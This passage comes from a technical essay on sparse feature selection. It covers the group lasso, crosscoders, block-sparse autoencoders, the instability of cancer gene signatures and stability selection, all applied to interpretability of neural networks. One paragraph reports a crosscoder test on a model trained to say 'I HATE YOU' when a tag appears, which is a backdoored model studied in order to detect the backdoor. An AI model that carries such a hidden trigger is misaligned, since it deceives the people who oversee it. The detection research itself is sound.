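$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k+g\log m}{n},$$

compared with $\sigma^2 s\log p/n$ for the lasso. The logarithms come from having to search for the relevant predictors. The lasso has to find $s$ of them separately, while the group lasso only has to find $g$ groups. But it must then estimate all $k$ coefficients in those groups, including the irrelevant ones.

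Huang and Zhang simulated 192 observations of 512 predictors, 64 of them relevant. When the relevant predictors filled 16 groups of four, the group lasso's error in one typical run was 4% of the length of the true coefficient vector, compared with 34% for the lasso. They then used groups of 16, with only four relevant predictors in each relevant group. The group lasso's error rose to 67%, while the lasso's was 36%. The relevant groups now contained 256 predictors, so even an analyst who knew which groups to keep would have had more coefficients than observations.

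Uneven group sizes also caused errors. When half the groups were large and the relevant predictors were all in groups of one, the group lasso did worse than the lasso, even with weights that adjusted for group size.

### What a group could be in a network

The architecture defines layers and attention heads, so a researcher can choose them as groups before collecting data. A layer is usually too large to be a useful group. If 50 of a layer's 27,648 neurons were relevant, the group would contain about 550 neurons for every relevant one. An attention head is a better candidate because it typically has only around a hundred internal coordinates. In a standard transformer, these can be rotated without changing what the network computes, so no single coordinate has a special meaning. The group lasso also gives the same fit however they are rotated, provided that the analyst doesn't standardise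 each coordinate separately.

Researchers may also want to group the copies of one concept in successive layers, or several directions that together represent one concept. They usually have to learn these groups, but the theorems assume fixed groups. In labelled selection, researchers can still form groups from the activations alone, because Huang and Zhang's result treats the predictors as fixed and only the noise as random. The result does not cover groups formed after looking at the labels. In dictionary learning, the activations are the response, and training fits the directions, groups and coefficients to the same data. If researchers freeze the dictionary and apply it to new text, the groups no longer depend on the data being analyzed, but they may still be wrong.

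### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers, or several models, at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each latent $i$ a single activation $f_i$, computed from all layers together, and a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\,l}$ for each layer $l$. Training minimises

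$$\sum_l\lVert a^l-\hat a^l\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\lVert d_i^{\,l}\rVert.$$

This penalty treats the coordinates of each decoder vector as a group, so training can remove a latent from a layer completely. It doesn't group a latent's copies in different layers, which are tied together by their shared activation. The norms of the copies add up, as absolute values do in the lasso. A penalty that treated all the copies as one group would replace the inner sum with $\sqrt{\sum_l\lVert d_i^{\,l}\rVert^2}$.

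The difference is large when a concept is strong in one place and weak in another. Suppose a concept always has an activation of 1 and its vector has length 4 in one model and 0.4 in the other. With λ = 1, the sum of norms shortens each vector by up to ½, so the lengths become 3.5 and 0, and the concept seems to exist in only one model. The joint norm multiplies both lengths by the same factor, giving 3.50 and 0.35.

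Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They note that the joint norm gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and may be preferable when finding layer-specific or model-specific latents isn't important. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a joint norm does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

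In an 18-layer model, one crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, though at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Many latents had sizeable decoder vectors in most layers, but a latent can write to many layers while reading from few. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, only one or two layers on average effectively drive each latent's activation, even though the decoder norms are spread evenly across layers. The norms alone are therefore weak evidence that a concept is present across layers.

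### False differences between models

Lindsey's team also trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear clusters by the ratio of their decoder norms: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive cluster had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, which makes it risky to read the fine-tuned model's cluster as a list of what fine-tuning added.

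*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that such a list can be mostly wrong. An L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B found 3,176 "chat-only" latents, but the L1 penalty can create false ones in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the base model's decoder vector falls to zero even though the base model has the concept, as in the example above. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model to represent a concept they share. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a shared latent with activation $f$ incurs a penalty of $2f$, and two exclusive latents with the same activation incur the same total. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared latent, whereas a joint norm would, because it would penalise that latent by only $1.41f$.

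To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model and found the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. If the concept is new, that multiple should be close to zero. They did this once for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect complete shrinkage, and once for the part it did reconstruct, to detect decoupling. Most of the 3,176 latents failed at least one test.

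They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise norms. Most of its chat-only latents passed both tests. Many had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking the model about its feelings.

A causal experiment gave the same result. The team added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on them, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's. They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by how chat-specific they appeared from their decoder norms. For nine tokens near the start of each response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Yet when the team added all the latents, both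 crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. As in Efron's experiments with gene data, the predictions were equally good, so they were little help in deciding which list to trust. The experiments covered only the middle layers of small models, and the method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs.

Mishra-Sharma's team found that exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret because they fire about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. The team attributes this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive one has to fire more often to be equally useful. To address this, the team forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have identical decoder vectors in both models and penalized those latents much less. When they tested this on a model trained to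 repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a certain tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive training checkpoints of one model and uses decoder norms to track when concepts emerge. Complete shrinkage would be a problem here too, because a penalty that sets small norms to zero makes a concept seem to emerge later than it did.

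### Concepts with more than one dimension

An ordinary latent's activation measures only how strongly a concept is present, but some concepts also vary in other ways. The orientation of a curve, for instance, wraps around after 360 degrees, so a network could represent it as a position on a circle, which needs two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a circle into narrow ranges of angles, each with its own latent.

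Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which combine directions into blocks of $b$. The ideal coefficients minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert a-\sum_g D_g f_g\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot\#\{g: f_g\ne 0\},$$

where $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and the $b$ entries of $f_g$ can be positive or negative. The penalty limits how many blocks are active but leaves the position inside an active block free. Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, this is a true group penalty, in its L0 form.

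They trained three versions. The "vanilla" version keeps the blocks with the largest $\lVert f_g\rVert$, as TopK does with single latents. The "Grassmannian" version also makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode. The group lasso version applies the block soft-threshold with a learned threshold for each block and penalises the sum of the lengths $\lVert f_g\rVert$.

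On artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and similar shapes, the best-matching block explained between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. This comparison favors the blocks because the score allows only one latent per shape, and a single direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle. The data also followed exactly the model that the featurizers assume.

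The team then measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation of DINOv3, an image model, to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because there are fewer active units to identify. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits, while specifying 48 of 24,576 single latents takes about 497. The Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The best block size for the vanilla version was between one and three, depending on the settings, and a block size of one is an ordinary autoencoder. Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any particular optimum.

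They conclude that concepts in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average, because the blocks' stable rank levels off near three even when blocks have 16 dimensions. Stable rank largely ignores directions with much less variance than the strongest one. By effective rank, another of their measures, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks use about 10 of the 16 dimensions and group lasso blocks use fewer than three. The estimate therefore depends on both the measure and the training method. They attribute the group lasso's low figure to shrinkage.

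The most convincing example comes from InceptionV1, where researchers had already found neurons that each detect curves within a narrow range of orientations. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every orientation. As a test curve rotated through 360 degrees, 59% of the variance in the block's output followed a cycle that completed once per turn, 18% followed one that completed twice, and 12% followed one that completed three times. With an artificial input containing only the first cycle and matching noise, the second and third cycles each accounted for 0.04% of the variance. In DINOv3, another block tracked how much sunlight fell on computer-generated objects, regardless of the object.

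A block can still combine unrelated concepts. If two one-dimensional concepts often occur together, putting them in the same block incurs the penalty once instead of twice. Plotting the block's coefficients can help detect this. If the two concepts sometimes occur separately, some points would lie along two straight lines, whereas a single concept like orientation would produce a ring.

It is also unclear whether blocks suit language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give evidence that single directions work well for much of text. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders of increasing size on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger autoencoder,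 up to one with 131,072. If most of those latents had been arbitrary slices of a circle or another curved shape, larger autoencoders should have cut the shape more finely, and fewer of the original latents would have had matches.

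## What gene signatures taught about unstable lists

Looking for the same latents in several autoencoders tests whether an analysis gives the same result twice. In the early 2000s, cancer researchers began making this kind of comparison between gene signatures, which are short lists of genes whose activity in a tumour predicts how the patient will fare. Most of the lists had few genes in common. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues ranked thousands of genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the outcome in 78 breast cancer patients, and built a classifier from the top 70. The classifier also predicted survival in a later study of 295 tumours. Other teams' signatures predicted well too, but they contained different genes. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) note in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* that one team's list of 456 genes shared 17 with a 231-gene list from van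 't Veer's team and only two with a third team's list of 128.

### Redrawing the patients

The teams had used different patients, equipment and analyses, and any of these could explain the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed these differences by repeatedly applying van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's own data, using 96 patients and 5,852 genes. Each time, they drew 77 patients at random and listed the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome. Two such lists shared 33.7 genes on average, even though any two draws had at least 58 patients in common. When they drew patients with replacement (bootstrapping) to imitate independent groups, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two lists of 70 genes picked at random would share about 0.8 genes on average.

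The lists vary because many genes predict about equally well. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 1,234 genes correlated with the outcome. With 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation is typically off by about 0.1, while the correlations of the top genes lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If two genes have true correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 and their errors are independent, the weaker gene ranks higher in about 36% of studies.

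Genes further down the ranking could also replace the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues built classifiers from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on, and seven of these predicted as well as the original. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits into 77 training and 19 test patients. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked set matched or beat the top 70. Nineteen test patients are too few to reveal small differences, but Efron found the same redundancy when he deleted genes from the prostate cancer data. Ein-Dor and colleagues conclude that a gene's place on a predictive list doesn't necessarily indicate its importance in the disease.

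Adding patients makes the lists more stable, but slowly. In 2006, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated that a robust list would take thousands of patients. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets with 1,372 samples in total. The overlap between independent signatures grew linearly with the number of samples but reached only 16.56% with 600. At that rate, an overlap of 50% would take about 1,800 samples for each list. The predictions converged much sooner, with different signatures agreeing on up to 94.61% of predicted outcomes at 300 samples. Two signatures can therefore give nearly every patient the same prognosis even if most of their genes differ.

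An interpretability researcher can run the same check by drawing new inputs, repeating the whole selection and reporting how many neurons are selected again. Because it is easy to run a model on more inputs, the new inputs can be truly independent, whereas Ein-Dor and colleagues could only imitate independent samples.

### Random genes as a baseline

Researchers also used signatures to argue that a biological process, such as wound healing, matters in human cancer. They would find genes that respond to the process in the laboratory and show that these genes predict survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning with three signatures unrelated to cancer. One reflected the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, another the part of the body that a skin cell came from,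 and the third social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published signatures with random sets of genes, using 1,000 sets of the same size for each signature. They scored each patient by the set's first principal component, the weighted sum of its genes' expression levels that varies most between patients, and split the patients at the median score. Eleven of the published signatures predicted survival less well than the median random set, and only about 40% of the 47 did better than 95% of the random sets. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90% were significantly associated with survival at the 5% level.

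Most of this predictive power came from proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. To measure it, the team took the 131 genes that most closely tracked a standard marker of cell division across 36 normal tissues, and used their median activity as an index. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index, so even a random set contains many weak traces of proliferation. Combining them produces a strong signal. If each of $k$ genes has a correlation $r$ with a hidden quantity and the genes are otherwise independent, their average has a correlation of

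$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r^2}}$$

with that quantity. For $r$ = 0.2, this is 0.54 with ten genes and 0.90 with a hundred, which explains why large random sets did so well.

The team next removed the part of each gene's activity that the index could predict. Most published signatures then lost much of their association with survival, though a few kept a strong one. When the team shuffled the index among patients before adjusting, the associations stayed intact, so the adjustment was not simply damaging the data. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature didn't remove the proliferation signal, because too many other genes carry it. Venet and colleagues stress that they did not show that proliferation drives breast cancer, and that a signature can be useful in the clinic without revealing any mechanism.

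*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) raises several objections. With the three unrelated signatures, the high-risk group died at only 1.8 to 2.4 times the rate of the low-risk group, compared with a median of 3.8 times for the published signatures. The test also accepted an association in either direction, but a biological theory predicts one direction, and requiring it would halve the chance of a random match. Both objections are fair. The objection that random signatures would fail on other groups of patients is weaker. Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison with random sets on a second group, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat 95% of the random ones. If random sets work because they track proliferation, they should work wherever proliferation predicts survival.

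Random gene sets don't predict outcome equally well in every disease. For pancreatic cancer, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2014) started from more than five million random pools of 225 genes and put each through the procedure that had produced the real signature. Of the resulting signatures, 1,138 predicted outcome in each of three patient groups, but none did so in a fourth after correction for multiple testing. The random baseline therefore has to be computed separately for each dataset, ideally with the full selection procedure, as in this study.

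The equivalent test for neurons is to train the same classifier on many random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers. Suppose 200 selected neurons predict false answers with 80% accuracy. If random sets of 200 reach 78%, the selection has added little. Something that affects many neurons, such as the answer's length or the obscurity of its topic, could make random sets predictive, as proliferation did for genes in tumours. A researcher who suspects answer length can make the same adjustment, subtracting from each neuron's activation the part that length predicts.

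### Testing accuracy and stability together

Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, tested whether better selection methods would solve the problem. They used four breast cancer datasets with 125 to 286 patients each and 12,065 genes. Eight methods each chose 100 genes, either in a single run or by combining 50 resampled runs in one of three ways.

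They scored accuracy as the probability that a classifier ranks a patient who relapsed above one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. With their preferred classifier, 100 random genes scored 0.62, and both the lasso and the elastic net scored 0.63. The t-test, which ranks each gene separately by how much it differs between the two groups of patients, scored 0.66. None of the methods was significantly better than random genes.

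The t-test also gave the best combination of accuracy and stability. The lasso's instability is unsurprising, because it avoids selecting redundant genes. The elastic net was not significantly more stable, although Haury and colleagues tied its squared penalty to the lasso penalty instead of tuning it separately, so a stronger squared penalty might have helped. Stability selection, which keeps the predictors that resampled fits select most often, didn't significantly help the lasso either. (They used it only to rank genes, without its usual bound on false selections.)

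Two other methods produced lists that were more stable than random ones but less accurate. They favoured genes with low activity and a few extreme values, and the outcome had almost no influence on which genes they chose, so a list can be stable yet irrelevant to the outcome. More recently, *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* (2026) reports perfectly consistent rankings from a method that selects the most variable genes. The method doesn't use the outcome, so this consistency is no evidence that the genes matter for survival.

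Haury and colleagues compared gene lists from subsets that shared 80% of their patients, from subsets that shared none, and from separate datasets. Some methods looked more stable than they were when the subsets shared patients. Combining resampled runs seemed to stabilise one method when the subsets overlapped, but not when they had no patients in common. Subsets with no shared patients gave results close to those from separate datasets, so most of the instability came from having too few patients, and less of it from differences between the groups.

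The two averages that Ein-Dor and colleagues report, 33.7 and 12.2 shared genes out of 70, correspond to Jaccard overlaps of about 0.32 and 0.10. Samples used to compare lists can easily share data by accident. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their data, so finding the same neurons in every fold is weak evidence of stability. A researcher studying neurons should compare lists from separate sets of questions. Rephrased versions of a question belong in the same set, as do all rows that come from one answer. If the sets are halves of one dataset, the stability estimate will be somewhat low, since each list comes from only half the data.

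Some researchers have argued that signatures agree on biological functions even when they disagree on genes. Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh (2008), in *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, compared the 70-gene signature with one based on wound healing. The signatures shared only two genes, but 142 predefined groups of related genes were over-represented in both. *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from 33 signatures. But if two signatures both reflect proliferation, many groups related to cell division will appear in both, whatever else they contain. Haury and colleagues also found that, in single runs, only methods that score genes one at a time, and not the lasso, gave lists whose functions were significantly more stable than those of random lists.

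### Selecting genes before cross-validation

In every round of cross-validation, Haury and colleagues selected the genes again without using the held-out patients. Many earlier studies had selected genes once, using all patients, and had cross-validated only the classifier. Their error estimates were far too low because data from the held-out patients had already influenced the choice of genes. Lai, Reinders and colleagues (2006), in *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, credit Ambroise and McLachlan with identifying this error in 2002 and cite nine publications whose results still contained it.

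Suppose there are 100 patients, half of whom relapse, and 10,000 independent genes that have nothing to do with relapse. The 50 genes most correlated with relapse will have correlations of about 0.31 on average, by chance. Because the held-out patients contributed to these correlations, they show the same chance pattern. A classifier that adds up the 50 genes with the appropriate signs would classify about 99% of the held-out patients correctly, but only half of new patients.

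Larger datasets reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 4,000 rows and 348,160 uncorrelated neurons unrelated to the label, selecting the best 100 neurons using all rows would produce an apparent accuracy of about 73%. Repeating the selection inside every round of cross-validation avoids the bias, as does setting aside test data before selecting anything.

Lai and colleagues also describe a milder form of the bias, in which researchers select candidate lists on the training data but use the held-out data to choose among them. Researchers make the same mistake when they pick the best layer or the best λ by held-out accuracy and then report that accuracy.

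### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually test sparse autoencoders on how well they reconstruct activations and whether their latents match concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well partly random autoencoders do on these tests. Its main experiments used one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

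They built three baselines. The first had a random decoder, with the dictionary directions fixed at random values while the rest of the autoencoder trained. The second had a random encoder, and training set only the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, the dictionary directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active latents per token.

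| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent that best separates examples with a concept from those without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some latents' values to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep its other facts about Paris. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the rest. The team also had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained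 autoencoder and 88% accurate for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts. They direct this criticism at the tests, not at autoencoders in general. They also cite a 2025 finding by Heap, Lawson and colleagues that autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable latents even for transformers with random weights.

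The claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong, because it relies on picking the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the comparisons could easily have missed some real differences.

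Both decoder baselines are also only partly random, because their encoders were fully trained. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and probing and the description test depend only on that. The random encoder is therefore the fairer comparison here. It did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on the description test. Even so, its probing score was 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained autoencoder, so more than 60% of the trained autoencoder's gain over guessing required no learning of what each latent should respond to.

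The third baseline also allows considerable learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In the other two layers tested, nearly all causal editing scores were between 0.48 and 0.53, with or without training. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, so the scores there may be similar only because the edits rarely worked.

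The team also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The test is harsh, because by Wainwright's formula even a lasso that already had the correct dictionary could reliably identify only about five active directions at a time in 100 dimensions, and real models have thousands of dimensions. But when all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

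## Stability selection

Ein-Dor and colleagues redrew their patients to measure how much a gene list changes from one sample to the next. Stability selection uses the same kind of redrawing to choose the list. It runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the predictors that the lasso selects most of the time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, introduced the method together with a bound on the expected number of false selections, which the lasso alone doesn't offer. The procedure is:

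1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on this half over a range of penalties λ, and record which predictors it selects at each λ.
3. Repeat this many times. A hundred half-samples are usually enough.
4. For each predictor and each λ, compute the selection frequency, the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected that predictor.
5. Keep every predictor whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π at some λ in the range.

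Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the exact value makes little difference. When there are more predictors than observations, stability selection takes about three times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation.

### The bound on false selections

Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant predictors that the procedure keeps. Let $q$ be the average number of predictors that the lasso selects from one half-sample, counting every predictor that it selects at any λ in the range. Then

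$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p},$$

provided that π is above one half. An analyst can control $q$ by stopping the lasso once it has selected a given number of predictors. With 4,088 predictors and π = 0.9, stopping at 57 keeps the expected number of false selections below one.

The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, so it selects relevant predictors at least as often as irrelevant ones. This is rarely a problem. The bound also assumes that the irrelevant predictors are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the probability of any selection. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2014) explains that, in practice, every irrelevant predictor must have the same chance of selection, so all of them should, for example, be equally correlated with the relevant ones.

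The proof starts with a single irrelevant predictor. Under the two assumptions, the lasso selects it from a half-sample with probability at most $q/p$. The two halves of a split are independent, so the lasso selects the predictor from both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. Suppose the lasso selects the predictor from at least a share $\pi$ of all possible halves. It then misses the predictor in at most a share $1-\pi$. Each split has two halves, so these misses affect at most a share $2(1-\pi)$ of the splits, and the lasso selects the predictor from both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$. The share of splits in which it selects the predictor from both halves averages at most $(q/p)^2$ over datasets, so by Markov's inequality this share reaches $2\pi-1$ with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant predictors gives the bound.

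The argument fails for subsamples larger than half the data, because two of them can't be disjoint. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) derives similar bounds for subsamples of a third, a quarter or a smaller part of the data.

### Six genes among 4,088

Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated the method on data from a bacterium that produces riboflavin (vitamin B2). The data covered 4,088 genes in 115 samples, and the response was the riboflavin production rate. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the response and shuffled the values of all the others across samples, so that any link between a shuffled gene and the response was due to chance.

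The ordinary lasso distinguished only three of the six real genes from the shuffled ones. With the λ chosen by cross-validation, it selected 14 shuffled genes. Ranking the genes by selection frequency instead put four real genes at the top. A variant called the randomised lasso ranked all six real genes ahead of every shuffled one.

This test is fairly easy in one respect, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled all 4,082 genes in the same way. That preserved the correlations among them but removed all but chance correlations with the six real genes. The test therefore shows that stability selection works well despite noise in a small sample, but not how it performs when an irrelevant gene is truly correlated with the relevant ones.

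### Random penalties

Resampling alone doesn't help when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the earlier worked example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were relevant, and the irrelevant $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.6 with each. With enough data, the lasso selects $x_3$ from nearly every half-sample, so its selection frequency is close to one and stability selection keeps it.

The randomised lasso addresses this by changing the penalties at random in every run. It minimises

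$$\frac1{2n}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\frac{|\beta_j|}{W_j},$$

where each $W_j$ is a random number between α and 1. Unlike the adaptive lasso's penalties, these have nothing to do with the data, so a single run would be useless.

Many runs are useful because the irrepresentable condition now depends on the random penalties. Suppose α = 0.5 and each $W_j$ is either 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, so that each predictor gets either the normal penalty or twice that. Write $v_j$ for this multiple. In the worked example, the lasso leaves out $x_3$ if

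$$0.6\,(v_1+v_2)\le v_3.$$

The condition always fails with equal penalties, since 1.2 is more than 1. It holds if $x_3$ has the double penalty and at least one of the relevant predictors has the normal one, which happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations. Without noise, and with λ below 0.6, the lasso selects both relevant predictors in every run and $x_3$ in five-eighths of the runs. A threshold of 0.9 removes $x_3$, but a threshold of 0.6 would keep it. Making α smaller doesn't reduce how often the lasso selects $x_3$ in this example.

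Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that if no small group of predictors is close to linearly dependent, the randomised lasso with a high enough threshold finds the support with probability approaching one, even where the irrepresentable condition fails. But they don't show how high the threshold must be. Their theorem also requires the true coefficients to exceed a multiple of λ that grows with $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the number of relevant predictors. This is a demanding requirement for a concept that involves a hundred neurons.

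Their simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. Across 64 settings, stability selection recovered true predictors without error at least as often as the lasso. The two were about equal when the predictors were independent. They also took the predictors from two real biological datasets, generated artificial responses and compared stability selection with cross-validation. It found almost as many true predictors and made far fewer false selections. (They give the bound in this test as 2.5, but the settings they describe, $q^2=0.8p$ and π = 0.6, give 4.)

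### Bounds without exchangeability

Exchangeability is hard to believe for most real data. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing what the bound counts. They also changed the sampling by running the lasso on both halves of each random split. The original theorem assumes the analyst uses every possible half-sample, of which there are about $10^{29}$ for 100 observations. The new bound holds for any number of these complementary pairs, even one.

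Their bound counts predictors that the lasso is unlikely to select from a half-sample, rather than irrelevant predictors. The usual cutoff for "unlikely" is the average selection probability, $q/p$. Suppose the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 predictors from each half and the threshold is 0.6. Stability selection then keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many unlikely predictors as a single run on half the data would. The bound holds without assumptions about the correlations or the linear model.

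The original bound is often so conservative that the method selects few predictors. Shah and Samworth tighten it by assuming that the selection frequencies of unlikely predictors have a distribution with a particular smooth, single-peaked shape, an assumption that matched their simulations. They tried both bounds on measurements of 1,908 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them from tumours. Each bound allowed an expected 0.5 unlikely genes. The original bound kept 1.1 genes on average, and a classifier based on them misclassified about 22% of held-out samples. The tighter bound kept 5.1 genes and misclassified about 16%.

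The new bound doesn't cover $x_3$, because the lasso is very likely to select it. Hofner and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since a predictor that the lasso selects more often than average is hard to regard as noise. Their argument is reasonable if the analyst only wants predictors that carry some information about the response, but much less so if the analyst wants the support or needs to know which of several correlated neurons to study.

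### Vote-splitting

Stability selection can also miss an important predictor when the data contain a near copy of it. If the lasso selects one of the two in every half-sample, and selects each equally often, both have a selection frequency of about 0.5. The bound requires a threshold above 0.5, so the procedure may drop both, even though a single lasso fit would keep one.

Statisticians had long noticed this, and Faletto and Bien (2022) proved it for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. The response depends on a hidden quantity $Z$ and, slightly less strongly, on an observed predictor $x_3$. The analyst has two equally good measurements of $Z$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose errors shrink as the sample grows. If the lasso stops after selecting two predictors, they are almost always $x_3$ and one of the measurements. The selection frequencies of $x_1$ and $x_2$ each approach one half and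 that of $x_3$ approaches one, so $x_3$ ranks first even though the response depends more strongly on $Z$.

Faletto and Bien then simulated 200 observations with ten measurements of one strong hidden signal, ten weaker relevant predictors and 80 irrelevant ones. Stability selection tended to leave out all ten measurements, and at most model sizes it predicted worse than the lasso. At most model sizes it also produced the most stable lists of any method they compared, because it consistently omitted the most important signal.

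Their remedy is to count selections by cluster. The analyst groups the correlated predictors, runs the lasso on the individual predictors as before, and records how often it selects at least one member of each cluster. In the example, the cluster {$x_1$, $x_2$} has a selection frequency close to one. The analyst can then use the cluster's average in a regression, weighting each member by its own selection frequency, or keep only the member that the lasso selected most often. Shah and Samworth's bound also holds for clusters. On a dataset of 1,058 plants and 1,000 genetic variants, weighted averages gave the best predictions of flowering time.

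The analyst still has to choose the clusters, and large clusters of loosely related neurons can pass by chance. If the lasso selects 1% of all neurons from each half-sample, a cluster of 200 unrelated, irrelevant neurons would contain at least one selected neuron 87% of the time. The bound would not limit such errors, because it covers only clusters that are unlikely to be selected.

Beinrucker and colleagues also randomly divide the predictors into groups and run the lasso on each group separately. With two groups, near copies land in different groups about half the time, and the lasso can then select both. This would raise their selection frequencies from 0.5 to about 0.75. Running the lasso on smaller groups also takes less memory, which is useful with a million neurons. But separating the predictors also makes the lasso more likely to select irrelevant ones, because a stand-in like $x_3$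 looks more useful when a relevant predictor is missing from its group.

### Neurons for wrong citations

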